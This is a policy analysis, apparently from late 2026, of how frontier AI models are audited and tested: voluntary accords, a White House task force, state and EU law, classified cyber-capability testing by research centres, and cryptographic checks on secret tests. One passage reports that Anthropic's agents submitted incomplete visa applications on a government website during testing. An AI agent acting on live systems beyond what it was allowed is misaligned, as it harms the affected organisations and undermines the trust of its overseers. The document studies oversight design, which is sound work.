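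An existing law may give the promises a little force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk legal action. However, Duball notes that President Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

In 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but it is unclear whether those commitments outlasted it. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also found some evidence that the commitments had encouraged companies to report their progress, so voluntary promises can have some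 effect while the government is paying attention.

The Trump administration did return to the accord. On 3 December members of its AI task force met the signatories and agreed the first deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted by the broadcaster CNA (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
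| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Under this timetable, a company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to prepare, or could help the company write the standards and then be reluctant to criticise them. The statement as reported gives no date for the first audit and does not commit the companies to publishing anything.

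The accord also says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls operate as intended. Because it allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that their existing arrangements with outsiders meet the December deadline, even though none of these is a full compliance audit.

### An intelligence chief as overseer

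The task force is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and lists three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

Nothing made public gives the Force legal power to enforce the accord, but it has begun to oversee it. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in October that the government must make sure the commitments lead to action. He also said that after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A developer may well obey such an instruction without asking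 which law authorises it, particularly after Commerce's order in June.

Clayton, who now oversees the promises that private auditors check, coordinates the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, although the NSA's director reports to the Secretary of War. Those agencies want to use the models, and an audit that explained how to get past Harrow-4's safeguards would interest them for reasons other than safety. Harrow might ask its auditor to put less in writing if it expected the agencies to see the report. Anthropic has a further reason to worry, because one of the Force's members comes from the department the company is fighting in court.

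Clayton does have relevant experience as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies largely by making them disclose information that outsiders have audited. He can also see classified evidence that no private auditor has. An overseer who can see both the audits and the classified evidence might notice when a company's clean audit conflicts with what the intelligence agencies know.

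But he would have to be willing to contradict the companies in public. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies together repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be true, but an overseer who issues reassurances jointly with the companies will find it more awkward to criticise them later.

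### Letting the industry regulate itself

The Force's recommendations, due the day after the companies' second deadline, may include a new industry-run body. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that he based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and which oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the NSA and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the agencies that now share this work.

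Such a body could remove the conflict of interest between a company and its auditor. Harrow would pay a fee into a common fund, and the body would send an auditor Harrow had not chosen, much as in the Gujarat trial. But the companies might collectively control the body and agree on an easy standard, or on one so expensive that smaller rivals can't meet it.

The law limits this risk at FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. An AI body would have no such legal backing unless Congress provided it. If a voluntary body expelled Harrow, the company could still sell its models.

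If the Director of National Intelligence took the SEC's place as supervisor, an office that works mostly in secret would oversee a body that outsiders could trust only if its rules were public. The Force could avoid this by recommending a civilian supervisor, such as the Commerce Department or a new agency.

### State laws

California and New York legally require developers to keep their published promises but do not require an outside audit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess those risks. The report that accompanies a new model must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company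 could comply by stating that it had used none.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If Harrow's promise to test before release were in its framework, giving three customers early access could break the law. The attorney general would still have to find out about the early access, probably from a whistleblower, since Harrow's log showed nothing wrong.

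Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this general approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can then verify. The report accepts that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how few experts there are to share between the companies and their critics.

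New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require an annual outside audit either. California's legislature passed a bill with that requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

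Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year from 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* adds that the law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The group has an interest in the subject because its staff advised on the bill's wording and testified for California's new measures.

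The Illinois law improves on the accord by making audits compulsory and regular, and by requiring developers to publish a framework for the auditor to check them against. But developers still arrange the audits themselves, so an auditor's income is likely to depend on the company it examines. The first audits are also more than a year away. Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, and if it succeeds before 2028, the audits might never begin.

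In 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the state's term for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

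These laws should help Harrow avoid hiring an incompetent auditor, but they would do less to stop it from deliberately choosing a lenient one, since every auditor in Gujarat was certified too. A register would be more useful if the state also back-checked some audits and removed auditors who did bad work. A register could also worsen the shortage of auditors at first, because the few groups with experience inside frontier developers would presumably have to register before they could work in California, where several of the developers are based.

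### The EU's power to test models itself

In the EU, a civilian regulator can evaluate a model without waiting for the developer to hire an auditor. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this power to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for developers of the most capable ones. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

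Suppose Harrow sells Harrow-3 in Europe and reports that its safeguards work, but the AI Office has doubts. The office would normally ask for documents first. If they don't show whether Harrow has complied, Article 92 of the Act lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. Harrow must provide access, which can include the source code, or it could face a fine.

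If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require Harrow to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine Harrow, which can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office combines several roles, as the NSA does, but the legal duties are public, and a court can examine how the office applied them.

The EU still relies on company-hired evaluators for routine work. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator, but it knows that the AI Office can repeat the work. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks, though without the fixed 20% chance that made them a constant threat. How much the AI Office's power deters companies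 will depend on how often the office uses it and whether it can recruit people able to test the newest models.

The Act generally applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that Harrow uses only inside its American offices.

### Whether companies should choose their auditors

Speed is a good argument for letting developers appoint their own auditors. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators, while Illinois won't require developers to have an audit until 2028. To appoint auditors itself, a government would have to pass a law, write the rules and recruit people, and the models would keep changing in the meantime.

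Companies may also give more access to evaluators they trust. A law can force Harrow to hand over a list of documents, but Harrow's lawyers may read the list narrowly. An invited evaluator can talk to engineers informally and ask for things nobody thought to put in the law. A developer is also well placed to judge which evaluators understand its systems, whereas random assignment might send an expert in biological weapons to examine a reinforcement-learning run.

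Financial auditing is the usual precedent for letting AI developers hire their own auditors. Companies have long hired theirs, and investors still rely on the results. Transparency Coalition argues that an auditor risks its reputation each time it signs off on a company's accounts, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts.

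That example also supports the opposite view, because the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts. After Enron, Congress decided that reputation was not enough. Duflo and colleagues note that it put the auditors of public companies under a separate oversight body, which decides who may do the work, investigates them and sets fines. Three former SEC chairmen also supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a regulator now oversees the auditors. The accord also lets companies choose and pay their auditors, but it does not include a regulator to oversee them.

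The case for company-hired auditors is therefore much stronger when the purpose is to learn something than when it is to certify compliance. If Harrow wants help finding weaknesses in its safeguards, it has every reason to choose the most capable evaluator and little reason to want a flattering report, but it benefits from a lenient auditor when it wants a public statement that it kept its promises. A developer could sensibly choose its own evaluators to look for weaknesses while somebody else appoints the auditor who certifies compliance.

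A state or a self-regulatory body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each frontier developer for a fixed term. The developer could reject an auditor only for a specific conflict, such as recent work for a rival. It would pay a set fee into a common fund, and a second auditor would repeat part of the work without warning. In a field this small, the second auditor might be a competitor or former colleague of the first, so a public body such as CAISI would be a better choice if it had the staff. Somebody would also need the power to penalise the developer for a bad result, because otherwise it could ignore even a completely honest report.

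## Assessors with security clearance who do not set the standard

Even an auditor whom Harrow did not choose could not check the NSA's classified test without a security clearance. On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu to use assessors who already have clearances. Research centres that do classified work for the government would run the test, and the NSA's director would still decide which models are covered. The full text also accompanies the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

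Liu mainly objects that the NSA both helps write the standard and judges models by it. Liu also expects developers to avoid a voluntary test if they can't see it or check that the NSA applies it equally. That worry seems overstated for now, because the large developers have mostly cooperated and Commerce has given them good reason to. But a company that takes part because it fears export controls may still not trust the test.

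The centres are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. A university, nonprofit or company runs each one under a long-term contract with a sponsoring government agency. Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), so they can recruit scientists more easily than an agency can. Liu suggests four: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the nonprofit MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

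### Harrow-4 goes to a research centre

Under Liu's plan, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would still write the benchmark and set its thresholds. When Harrow volunteered Harrow-4, the Department of War would order one of the centres, say Lincoln Laboratory, to test it. Harrow would give the laboratory access to the model directly, under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory would run the test on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each part of the standard, it would report that Harrow-4 "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". The NSA's director would then make the decision.

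| Document | Who writes it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and thresholds | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Those agencies and the laboratory |
| Order to test Harrow-4 | Department of War | The department and the laboratory |
| Confidentiality agreement | Harrow and the laboratory | Both |
| Classified report, with logs | The laboratory | The department, then the NSA's director |
| Decision on coverage | The NSA's director | The NSA; Harrow learns the outcome |

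The "undetermined" category is an improvement because the director would know when a score alone did not settle the question. Ten runs with six successes, for example, are not enough to establish whether a model's true success rate is above 50%, so an honest laboratory would report "undetermined". But Liu does not say what should follow such a result, so the director would have full discretion in the cases where an outside opinion would help most.

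If the laboratory reported that Harrow-4 does not exceed the threshold and the director designated it anyway, the disagreement would be recorded only in files inside the Department of War. The inspector general or a congressional committee could find it if they knew to ask. Harrow would see only the decision. Liu expects the director's decision to be documented, but does not require the director to explain a departure from the report or tell anyone about it.

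In August De Mooy proposed procedures that would fill this gap. A developer would receive a written explanation, with only narrow redactions, and could appeal to another government authority. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. A simpler addition would require the director to notify the inspector general whenever the decision contradicts the laboratory's finding. These notices would take almost no work and reveal none of the tasks.

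The laboratory would probably also notice faulty tasks. If six of the 50 tasks were impossible, its engineers would see every model fail the same six and could try those tasks themselves. But Liu asks the laboratory to assess models against the benchmark, and doesn't clearly ask it to check the benchmark itself. The order to test Harrow-4 should require both.

### How independent the centres are

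The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires an FFRDC to operate "with objectivity and independence" and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. These requirements are hard to reconcile, which causes little trouble for most research but matters more when the sponsor has an interest in the result.

The IDA centre is the clearest problem. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) names the NSA as its sponsor, and IDA says the centre has supported the NSA's work on codes and intelligence from the start. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) says that a centre's primary sponsor approves all its work and assesses its performance every year. If IDA's centre tested Harrow-4, the NSA would be supervising the people meant to act as a check on the NSA,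 so Liu's own argument should rule that centre out.

The Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, sponsors the other three and also sits on the Super Intelligence Force. In February he confirmed that the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic was "under review", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is ‘Under Review’*. The department has been fighting the company in court since March. If Anthropic submitted a model under Liu's plan, Michael's office would supervise the laboratory that tested it.

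Nothing suggests that Michael's office has ever pressed a centre to change a technical finding, and the centres have some protection. Their contracts can last up to five years and are usually renewed without competition, and a sponsor that dropped Lincoln Laboratory would struggle to replace it. The Congressional Research Service found one Energy Department centre that had operated under the same contract since 1964. But a sponsor can apply pressure without ending a contract, by giving the next project to another centre or marking down the annual review. In October the department announced a new framework for measuring its centres' performance, in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The framework may simply be good management, but its effect on the centres' independence will depend on what it rewards.

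AI developers don't fund the centres, but they can fund the organisations that run them. A university, for example, can accept research money from an AI company while its FFRDC tests the company's model. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* reported in 1996 that the Pentagon had not exerted strong control over what parent organisations did outside their centres.

Individual engineers can have conflicts too, such as shares in a developer or a job offer from one. The Pentagon has had trouble checking for these. In 2017 it began a trial that gave some centres easier access to contractors' confidential data. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) found that not all of the centres were renewing their staff's financial disclosures each year, as their agreements required, and that the Pentagon had no process for checking that the centres followed the data protections. Harrow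 would want both problems fixed before it handed over its most valuable model.

Liu could avoid the Pentagon by using the Energy Department's FFRDCs, which include Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge. These labs employ many people with clearances and run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. They answer to the Secretary of Energy, who did not write the NSA's benchmark and is not in court with Anthropic. They may know less than the NSA's usual contractors about how spies break into networks, but the NSA could supply that knowledge when writing the tasks.

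### Staff, computers and thirty days

The Pentagon measures its centres' capacity in staff-years, each equal to 1,810 hours of technical work. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the new work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually. This is less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows all the Pentagon's centres, but a lot for any one of them. According to GAO, the Software Engineering Institute had 203 staff-years of defence work in 2021, so it would have to divert roughly 19% to 29% of that capacity unless it hired more people.

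Hiring could be slow. In June a Pentagon review of its laboratories and research centres found backlogs in security clearances, difficult hiring procedures and too little money for buildings, as Defense News' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds* (2026) reports. Liu is right that these centres already have secure premises and cleared staff, but they may have few spare people who can evaluate a frontier model.

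Liu budgets $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The later figure looks plausible for staff. The Software Engineering Institute's defence work cost about $412,000 per staff-year in 2021, and at that rate 38 to 58 staff-years would cost $16 million to $24 million. The rest would have to cover computing, whose cost is harder to predict. The laboratory can't send classified tasks to Harrow's ordinary servers without exposing them, so it needs enough approved hardware to run Harrow-4 itself. Each extra copy of the model is also another that could be stolen.

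The time limit is tight. David Sacks said that the order's 30 days are calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), which leaves about 21 working days. Liu's estimates allow for 20 to 30 evaluators and 15 to 30 models a year. Suppose the centres have 24 evaluators and receive 24 models. Each model then gets one staff-year of work, and finishing that in a month takes 12 people. The centres can therefore handle two models at a time. If models arrive at random, at an average of two a month, the chance that three or more arrive in a particular month is:

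1 − e^−2 × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.32

The centres would receive more models than they could finish assessing on time in about a third of months. The actual share might be higher, because developers often release models close together to compete with one another.

Several changes could reduce the pressure. Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. That would mean fewer full tests, although someone would have to run a shorter test to identify those models. Harrow could give the laboratory an early version so that staff could get the hardware and software working before the 30 days began. Liu proposes a one-year pilot if the full budget isn't available. A pilot could start with models that are already public, because missing a deadline wouldn't delay anyone.

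### Published criteria for early access

Liu's other recommendation is about the trusted partners, which the government helps choose using unpublished criteria. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access to restricted models at roughly 100 in August. Early access helps a company defend itself but also gives it a commercial advantage, and every additional partner could leak the model.

NIST would write the criteria, consult the NSA and CISA, and take public comments. Liu proposes four draft criteria. An applicant would need a specific use for the model in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model safe, and logs of how its staff used it. Its commercial gain would have to match the public benefit. Doing business with the developer would neither qualify nor disqualify an applicant. The government would periodically check that each partner still met the criteria.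 Liu estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to write and under $1 million a year to maintain.

These criteria would be useful, but some of them conflict. A rural water utility might have a good reason to want Harrow-4 but only two people to secure it. It might do better with access through a cleared security firm than with the model itself. A large cloud company could protect the model easily, but its commercial gain might far exceed the public's gain in security. NIST would have to weight the criteria, because otherwise officials could justify almost any choice.

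Liu cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a warning. CISA set up this partnership with industry in 2021 without publishing clear conditions for joining, and the first members were mostly large technology and telecoms companies. CISA's advisory committee later told it to clarify how organisations could join. Liu wants NIST to publish the new criteria before the government chooses any partners, but officials were already approving partners by 25 June, according to the index released in the Protect Democracy lawsuit. NIST could still apply the criteria to existing partners at their first review.

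### Three schemes that already separate testing from judging

The federal government has used outside testers for security products since the 1990s. Three of its schemes show what the separation achieves.

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, approves commercial products such as firewalls for use in national-security systems. The NSA works with vendors and laboratories on security requirements for each type of product, then publishes them. The maker of a firewall hires a private laboratory, accredited by NIST, to carry out the published tests. NIAP's reviewers check the laboratory's report before adding the firewall to the approved list. NIAP expects an evaluation to take no more than about six months, although vendors may spend much longer preparing.

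NIAP has approved products that passed easy tests. In 2002 it certified Microsoft's Windows 2000 against requirements written for systems with cooperative users and only casual attempts to break in. Windows 2000 still needed security patches for years afterward. The NSA later moved to narrower and more specific requirements. GAO found in 2006 that NIAP had no good measures of whether its evaluations were effective.

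NIST and Canada's cyber-security centre jointly validate encryption modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. Federal agencies generally have to use validated modules. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module against a public standard, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. In the programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules they examined.

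Its biggest practical problem is delay. In recent years, many modules have waited more than a year for the government to review a finished laboratory report. A vendor that fixes a flaw may need a new review, so an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that has not been validated.

Validation has also missed serious flaws. In 2010 a German security firm showed that it could open several brands of encrypted USB drives without the password. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking signal every time. The encryption inside the drive had passed validation, but the laboratory had not tested the program. In 2017 academic researchers found that certified security chips made by Infineon were generating weak keys, which affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. They found the flaw by studying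 the public keys that the chips had produced, but outsiders could not check a classified test in this way.

The third scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Liu uses as a model, covers cloud services. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls. A cloud company pays an accredited assessor to check its service against the controls, and an official at a federal agency reads the assessor's report and decides whether to accept the risk. Companies have reported spending from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. Before the programme began automating its checks in 2025, approval often took a year or more. In 2023, hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email on Microsoft's cloud, even though it had FedRAMP approval. A government review board blamed Microsoft's security practices and recommended that FedRAMP re-examine services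 it had already approved.

| | Standard | Tester | Final decision | Who pays the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAP | NSA, published | Private laboratory | NSA | Vendor |
| Encryption modules | NIST, published | Private laboratory | NIST and Canada's cyber centre | Vendor |
| FedRAMP | NIST's controls, published | Private assessor | The agency that wants the service | Cloud company |
| Liu's proposal | Treasury, NSA and CISA, classified | FFRDC | NSA's director | Taxpayers |

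FedRAMP separates the roles more completely than Liu's proposal does. NIST writes the controls, an assessor tests the service, and an agency that will bear the consequences decides whether to approve it. Liu would move only the testing to a separate assessor. The NSA would still help write the standard and decide which models met it, which is the combination Liu criticises.

NIAP is a closer match, because the NSA has both of those roles there too. Vendors can tolerate this because they can read the requirements, rehearse the tests and dispute the results. About 30 countries also accept one another's certificates under the system that NIAP belongs to, which would be much harder if they couldn't read the requirements. Combining the roles seems to do less harm when the standard is public.

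Liu's proposal handles payment better than all three existing schemes. In those schemes, vendors choose and pay the laboratories, so a laboratory has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by the company. Government reviewers check each report, which reduces that risk but also causes much of the delay. With an FFRDC, the taxpayer pays and Harrow has no say in who does the work.

None of the existing schemes comes close to finishing in 30 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of their time goes on paperwork and on fixing problems so that the product can pass. The laboratory would only have to measure Harrow-4, which would not need to pass anything.

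### A stronger civilian tester

CAISI could do the testing instead. Liu doesn't choose it, arguing that its budget is too small for so many tests in 30 days and that it isn't one of the national-security bodies that the order puts in charge. The budget argument is weak, because Liu would spend two to five times CAISI's $10 million budget on the FFRDCs every year. CAISI could use that money to hire testers and rent secure premises, and its agreements with developers already support testing in classified environments.

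Pay is a better reason. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Congress could exempt some of CAISI's jobs from those limits, or let CAISI direct the testing while an FFRDC supplied the staff.

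CAISI's greater weakness is that it stopped publishing its assessments when the White House told it to. A legal duty to publish would help, because officials can't cancel a statute by instruction. The law could require CAISI to test every covered model, receive the NSA's results, and publish an unclassified summary of any disagreement. A president who disliked its findings could still replace its director or propose cutting its budget, but would have to do so openly. CAISI would also need enough experts to use its legal power. NIST had too few when it accepted Dual EC.

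The national laboratory proposal would create a new FFRDC under the Department of Commerce, with CAISI helping to oversee it. The small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which it puts at about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and help write international standards. Some of its staff would need clearances.

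A laboratory under Commerce would be independent of the NSA and the Department of War. But the proposal presents the laboratory as a tool for promoting American AI exports, and a finding that Harrow-4 was dangerous would make Harrow-4 harder to sell abroad. Commerce has also used its own powers against a developer, by restricting Fable 5. Congress could limit the conflict of interest by keeping export promotion out of the laboratory's mission and guaranteeing the laboratory's right to publish.

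Recent FFRDCs have opened about 18 months after they were first announced. NIST's existing cybersecurity centre, which MITRE runs, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the signing of the contract. If Commerce announced a laboratory in January 2027, it would probably open in mid-2028.

### What Congress has proposed

No federal law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing appears to have passed by 4 December 2026, though several proposals would move toward such a requirement.

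The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Congressional Research Service described in July as a discussion draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier models. De Mooy notes that the bill would identify these models partly by the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Harrow could get around that threshold by making a model more capable after the main training run. The Congressional Research Service also listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation before deployment. That bill is mainly about discrimination, so it would do little to check a hacking test.

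The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. The department is outside the Pentagon and already sponsors laboratories with cleared staff. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents, but Congress would learn of a failure only after it had caused harm.

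All of these proposals face a deadline, because bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. The annual defence authorisation act is often the quickest route for a smaller measure. Congress used it to write FedRAMP into law in December 2022, and the act passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses. A similar provision could require an FFRDC to repeat some of the NSA's tests and report any differences to the armed services and intelligence committees, which already handle classified material. This would place no new duty on developers.

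### Which design fixes which fault

A secret test can go wrong because its tasks are faulty, officials treat companies unequally, or the people in charge have an interest in the result. Even a sound test can fail to convince outsiders. The designs differ in which of these problems they address.

| Design | Errors in the test | Unequal treatment | Conflict of interest | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
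| FFRDC under the Department of War | Likely to find many | Could notice it | Removes developers' money, keeps the department's interest | Little change |
| FFRDC under the Energy Department | Likely to find many | Could notice it | Also removes the department's control | Some gain |
| CAISI with a legal duty | Only with more expert staff | Could notice and publish it | Civilian, but inside Commerce | Large gain if it publishes |
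| National AI laboratory | Likely to find many, from about 2028 | Could notice it | Commerce's interest in exports | Some gain if it publishes |
| Private laboratories with a public standard | Outsiders can find them too | Companies can compare results | Developers pay the tester | Large gain, but developers could train on the tasks |

Liu's proposal is best suited to catching errors. A second group of engineers who had to run the tasks and explain the results would probably find mistakes like AISI's misconfigured router. Having this second group would be worthwhile even if nothing else changed, and a pilot could begin sooner than any of the other new arrangements.

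Unequal treatment is harder to detect. If the department sent Harrow's model to Lincoln Laboratory and a rival's to MITRE, neither centre could tell whether the two companies had received the same time limit. One centre should therefore see every result, even if others helped with the testing. It would also have to see the NSA director's decisions, because bias might enter after the test. Under Liu's proposal, if the centre found that the director had favoured one company, it would report this to its sponsor, which is in the same department as the director.

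## Checking a secret test without revealing it

A research centre with cleared staff could look for faults in the NSA's test, but Harrow and the public would have to trust its findings. Outsiders can check some facts about a secret test themselves, such as whether the NSA gave two companies' models the same tasks or whether a particular model got a particular score. Most of the methods for doing this come from cryptography, and nothing public suggests that the NSA uses any of them for its AI test.

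### Committing to a test in advance

Harrow's auditor identified each version of Harrow-3 by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into a 256-bit number. Anyone who has the file can calculate its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

The NSA could use a hash to commit to a test. Before testing any model, it would put the tasks, time limits, scoring rules and threshold into a file and publish the file's hash. Months later, a cleared inspector, perhaps from the inspector general's office, would calculate the hash of the file the testers used. If someone had changed one character of a task, or moved the threshold after seeing Harrow-4's score, the hashes would differ. The inspector could announce whether they matched without describing the test.

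A short secret needs extra protection. Suppose the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the NSA publishes the hash of that number alone. A developer can hash 0, then 1, and so on, and compare each result with the published one. This takes at most 101 tries, which a laptop can finish in a fraction of a second. To prevent it, the NSA would add a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

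commitment = hash(salt, threshold)

With a 128-bit salt, the developer would have 101 × 2^128 combinations to try. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about a billion trillion years. The inspector would receive the salt along with the threshold, so they would need only one calculation.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing tests on subjects such as bioterrorism with the correct answers hashed, so that people could score a model without reading the answers. That is a harder problem than the NSA's, because anyone who can check an answer can also keep guessing until one matches. The NSA only has to let outsiders check the tasks it chooses to release, so it can keep its salts secret until it releases those tasks.

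To release tasks one at a time, the NSA would need a hash tree. It would hash each task with its own salt, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remained. For four tasks, where h1 to h4 are the hashes of the salted tasks:

A = hash(h1, h2)
B = hash(h3, h4)
published hash = hash(A, B)

If a software company fixes the flaw that task 3 relies on, the NSA can publish task 3, its salt, h4 and A. Anyone can then calculate h3, combine it with h4 to get B, and combine A with B to check whether the result matches the published hash. The other three tasks stay secret. A tree for 50 tasks has six levels, so revealing one task takes at most six extra hashes, or 192 bytes.

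A hash tree would make it safer to rely on the NSA to retire and publish ten tasks a year. If the agency chose the ten itself, it could publish sound tasks and keep faulty ones hidden. Once the NSA had published a numbered tree, a public lottery could choose the tasks instead. If a chosen task was still too dangerous to publish, the NSA could show it only to the inspector.

Commitments can also show whether the test used later is the one that was reviewed, as *TRUCE* (2024) proposes for private benchmarks. Lincoln Laboratory could examine the 50 tasks, have the NSA replace the six impossible ones, and record the hash of the corrected set. An inspector could then tell each developer whether its model had been tested on the set with that hash.

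The NSA could still cheat by publishing several commitments and later opening whichever one suited it. NIST had a similar problem with the NSA's elliptic curves, because it couldn't tell how many seeds the NSA had tried. A public, dated list with one commitment for each version of the test would prevent this. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) suggests a blockchain for this kind of record, but a notice in the Federal Register would work as well. Commitments take almost no effort to make, so the NSA could start with the next version of its test.

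### Running the test on sealed hardware

A commitment fixes the contents of the test but doesn't show that anyone ran it on Harrow-4. A secure enclave can provide some evidence of that. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also holds a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software loaded into the enclave. This signed report is called an attestation. Someone elsewhere can check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the hash against software they have already read.

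For Harrow-4, the procedure could work like this:

1. Harrow and the NSA each read and approve the software that will run the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave, and both check the attestation.
3. Harrow sends in its encrypted weights, and the NSA sends in its encrypted tasks.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides agreed to, and shuts down.

Harrow would never see the tasks, and the NSA would never hold a readable copy of the weights. The attestation could include hashes of the model and the test, so an inspector could compare the test's hash with the NSA's published commitment.

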